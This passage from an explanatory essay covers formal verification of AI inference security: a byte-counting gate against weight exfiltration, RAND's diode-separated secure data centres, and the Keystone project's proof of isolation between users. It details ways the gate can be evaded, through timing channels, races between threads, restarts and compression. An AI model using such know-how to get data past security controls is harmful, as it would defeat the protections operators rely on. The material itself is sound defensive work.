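The third row suggests that no single person should be able to open the boundary, however good its proof is. The last row is the best argument for paying for the proof. As AI models get better at finding flaws, it becomes less reassuring that nobody has broken a hypervisor so far. A proof doesn't weaken in this way, as long as its assumptions hold.

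### Limiting how much data can leave

The permitted channel is the hardest part to secure, because it has to stay open. Gekker and colleagues give unauthorised exfiltration, the secret removal of data, as an example of what provable mechanisms should prevent. A simple mechanism is a gate that counts the bytes leaving the cluster and blocks further traffic at a limit. A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a limit that hardly affects users can make copying the weights very slow.

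```
def send(message):
    if state.sent + len(message) > LIMIT:
        return False
    state.sent = state.sent + len(message)
    network.write(message)
    return True
```

The theorem to prove is that, for any sequence of calls,

total bytes written to the network ≤ LIMIT

The invariant is that `state.sent` equals the number of bytes written so far and never exceeds `LIMIT`. The proof requires no assumptions about the GPU servers behind the gate, so it still holds if an attacker controls all of them, if their GPUs are replaced, or if vLLM changes.

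A proof of this function alone could miss two weaknesses in the code. If two threads call `send` at once, both may check the old value of `state.sent` before either changes it, and together they can exceed the limit. And if an attacker can restart the gate, the count may return to zero. The gate needs a lock and must store its count somewhere that survives a restart.

How much protection the limit gives depends on the size of the service. If the gate resets its count once a day,

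days to copy the weights = size of the weights / (daily limit · attacker's share of the traffic)

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and an answer averages 2,000 bytes. All figures here are invented.

| Answers per day | Daily limit | Time to copy if the attacker has all the traffic | Time if the attacker has 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 GB | 50 days | About 14 years |
| 1 billion | 2 TB | 12 hours | 50 days |

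An attacker could shorten these times by compressing the weights. A limit on the total is therefore useful for a small service but weak for a popular one, which would also need limits on each customer and each server.

A limit on bytes does little for small secrets. A 32-byte encryption key fits in a single answer, and so do the main ideas behind a new training method. An attacker inside the cluster can also send information through timing. If they can choose among 1,024 moments at which to send each message, the choice conveys

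log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

that the gate doesn't count. The attacker would need only 26 messages to send the key this way, but even at 10 million messages a day the weights would take more than two centuries. The gate could close this channel by releasing answers at fixed times, at the cost of some delay.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a whole facility for running trained models while protecting the weights, the algorithms and users' data from the most advanced nation-states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way links called data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between them.

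A data diode physically limits data to one direction. One common type is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can make data flow backwards. A diode pointing into a part of the system keeps secrets in but lets hostile input through, while one pointing out keeps attackers from sending anything in but doesn't stop secrets from leaving.

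An inference service needs traffic in both directions, since prompts come in and answers go out. Two diodes, one each way, would form a loop that an attacker could use like an ordinary connection. Security therefore depends heavily on the rules for what may cross, which makes them a good target for a proof. Such a proof might show that only well-formed answers of limited length can leave, and only in reply to requests that the facility has accepted. Designers also have to replace protocols such as TCP on each link, because they require the receiver to confirm what it has received, and a diode carries data only one way.

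RAND combines these boundaries with strict operating limits. The facility has limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people may enter. The designers include only the features its purpose requires and reserve formal methods for components that need high assurance.

These limits would block many of the attacks the sceptic points to. With little connectivity, a stolen password would be of little use to an outsider. Fixed software would prevent a supplier from adding malicious code to a routine update, and restricted access would make it harder to steal a disk. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the inference engine with a hostile prompt, but the stolen data would have to leave through the verified protocol. A supplier could also still tamper with components before delivery, and somebody could alter the model before installation.

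Keeping the software unchanged also removes the need to update its proof. Donaldson (2026) recounts that in 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification was hopeless for real programs because they keep changing. They thought somebody might spend years verifying a program only if "assured that the software would remain stable". RAND's design can give this assurance, but when somebody finds a flaw, the facility can't install a fix as easily as an ordinary cloud service can.

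RAND acknowledges that the limits rule out general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says operators can build them today with proven technologies. It also recommends starting on a detailed design and a prototype, so its claim that the parts work together still needs to be tested in practice.

### Keystone and the meaning of a correct answer

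A boundary around the whole facility can't stop one user's answer from reaching another user, because it lets all answers out. Ensuring that an inference engine never sends Alice's answer to Bob requires a proof about the engine itself. Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, aims to produce such a proof. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds it through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, the programme includes open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software.

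Donaldson, who leads work on Keystone and earlier helped build GPUVerify, names two dangers in particular: attacks that stop a service from responding, and failures of isolation between customers whose requests share a GPU. He thinks inference is an unusually good target for verification because it has a clean specification. A language model computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the tokens so far. If F repeats this calculation until the answer is complete, the engine should satisfy, for every request r,

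answer(r) = F(weights, prompt(r), random seed(r))

whatever other requests are running. The seed determines how the engine chooses among probable tokens. The engine in Shi and colleagues' attack violates this equation, because Bob's answer depended on Alice's prompt. A proof of the equation for the complete engine would therefore rule out that leak.

Fast engines use several techniques that make the proof difficult. Paged attention stores each request's KV cache in scattered blocks. Prefix caching reuses results when two prompts begin with the same text, and continuous batching adds and removes requests while others are still running. The Keystone team has to show that none of these techniques changes any answer.

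This specification seems to contradict the argument by Dodds of Galois that most software can't have a precise one. But the equation describes only the answer, not how to schedule requests or what to do when memory runs out. Even for the answer, the equation needs more work in at least four places:

- Rounding: the other requests in a batch can change the order in which a GPU kernel adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one the engine picks, and every later token may then differ too. The team could require a fixed order, which may slow the engine down, or allow a range of answers. A range that is too wide could let one user's prompt influence another's answer.
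- Timing: with prefix caching, an unusually quick reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The answers themselves are correct, so the equation doesn't rule this out. One solution is to share cached results only within one customer's account.
- Availability: an engine that never replies gives no wrong answers. Protection against denial of service needs a second theorem that every accepted request eventually finishes, along with assumptions about load and memory.
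- Delivery: a correct answer still has to reach the right person. In the ChatGPT incident, the cache library returned valid data to the wrong request, so the proof has to include the code that matches answers to connections.

Donaldson recommends fuzzing specifications as well as reviewing them, especially when AI writes the proofs. A useful test for Keystone would be to run the specification and an existing engine on the same prompts while varying the other requests in the batch. This would show early whether the specification is too strict for real hardware or too loose to protect users.

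Keystone started only recently, so its importance lies in the choice of what to prove. In the example with invented numbers, it would lower the risk from the serving framework, one of the two most likely routes to a compromise, instead of strengthening a boundary beneath the framework.

### Obstacles to adoption

Several obstacles would remain even if AI made proofs much easier to produce, including how quickly hardware changes. A proof that depends on a detailed model of one processor or GPU has to change with the next generation. If the proof takes a year and the hardware stays in service for four, the proof covers three quarters of the hardware's life at best. Faster proofs would help, but only if the manufacturer publishes an accurate description of the new device early enough.

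GPU firmware is often closed, so outsiders can't prove that a GPU keeps its customers apart. An operator can avoid part of this problem by putting the verified boundary outside the GPU servers, as with the gate that counts bytes, and treating everything behind it as hostile. This protects the weights from outsiders, but protecting users from each other would still take the manufacturer's cooperation or a separate set of GPUs for each customer.

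According to Galois' *High Voltage*, most critical infrastructure remains unverified because engineers with the right skills are scarce and the tools are fragmented. Galois and Math, Inc. are testing whether AI can cut the work of verifying real infrastructure from person-years to person-days. The RAND centre behind the secure data-centre design conceived and funded the project. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes an international fellowship to train large numbers of computer scientists in AI-assisted verification.

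Donaldson found that AI let him do serious work in Lean without previous experience. But he expects that people who ask an AI model whenever they get stuck will learn less in the long run, leaving fewer specialists and many more people who know enough to be effective. Those people may know enough to write proofs, which a program can check, but having fewer specialists is more worrying for specifications, because an experienced reader is still the main safeguard against mistakes in them.

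Proofs can also delay the release of new software. Donaldson cites reports from AWS about Dafny, where a small and apparently unrelated edit sometimes causes the automatic solver to reject code it had previously accepted. Engineers on AWS's verified authorisation engine found that the problem got worse as the code grew, until it delayed deployments. Donaldson thinks AI agents could repair such failures automatically, and proof assistants such as Lean depend less on automatic solvers. But a company that releases an urgent fix without waiting for its proof no longer has a verified component, so it needs to decide in advance who may do that and for how long.

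The biggest drawback for most AI companies would probably be lost flexibility. Their engineers expect to change serving code every day, log in to machines to investigate faults, and connect models to new tools. RAND's design prohibits or restricts much of this. A company competing to release new features has little reason to accept such limits for its main service, especially when customers can't easily tell a well-isolated service from a poorly isolated one.

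Governments could change these incentives as buyers. Taylor, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that Congress can fund the means of checking AI systems and that agencies can consider those means when they buy. Taylor has a stake in this, as the head of a company that develops AI for trusted results. A government could start with models used for national security, where RAND already considers the limits acceptable. It could require bidders to show which routes to the weights cross a verified boundary and who is authorized to open it.
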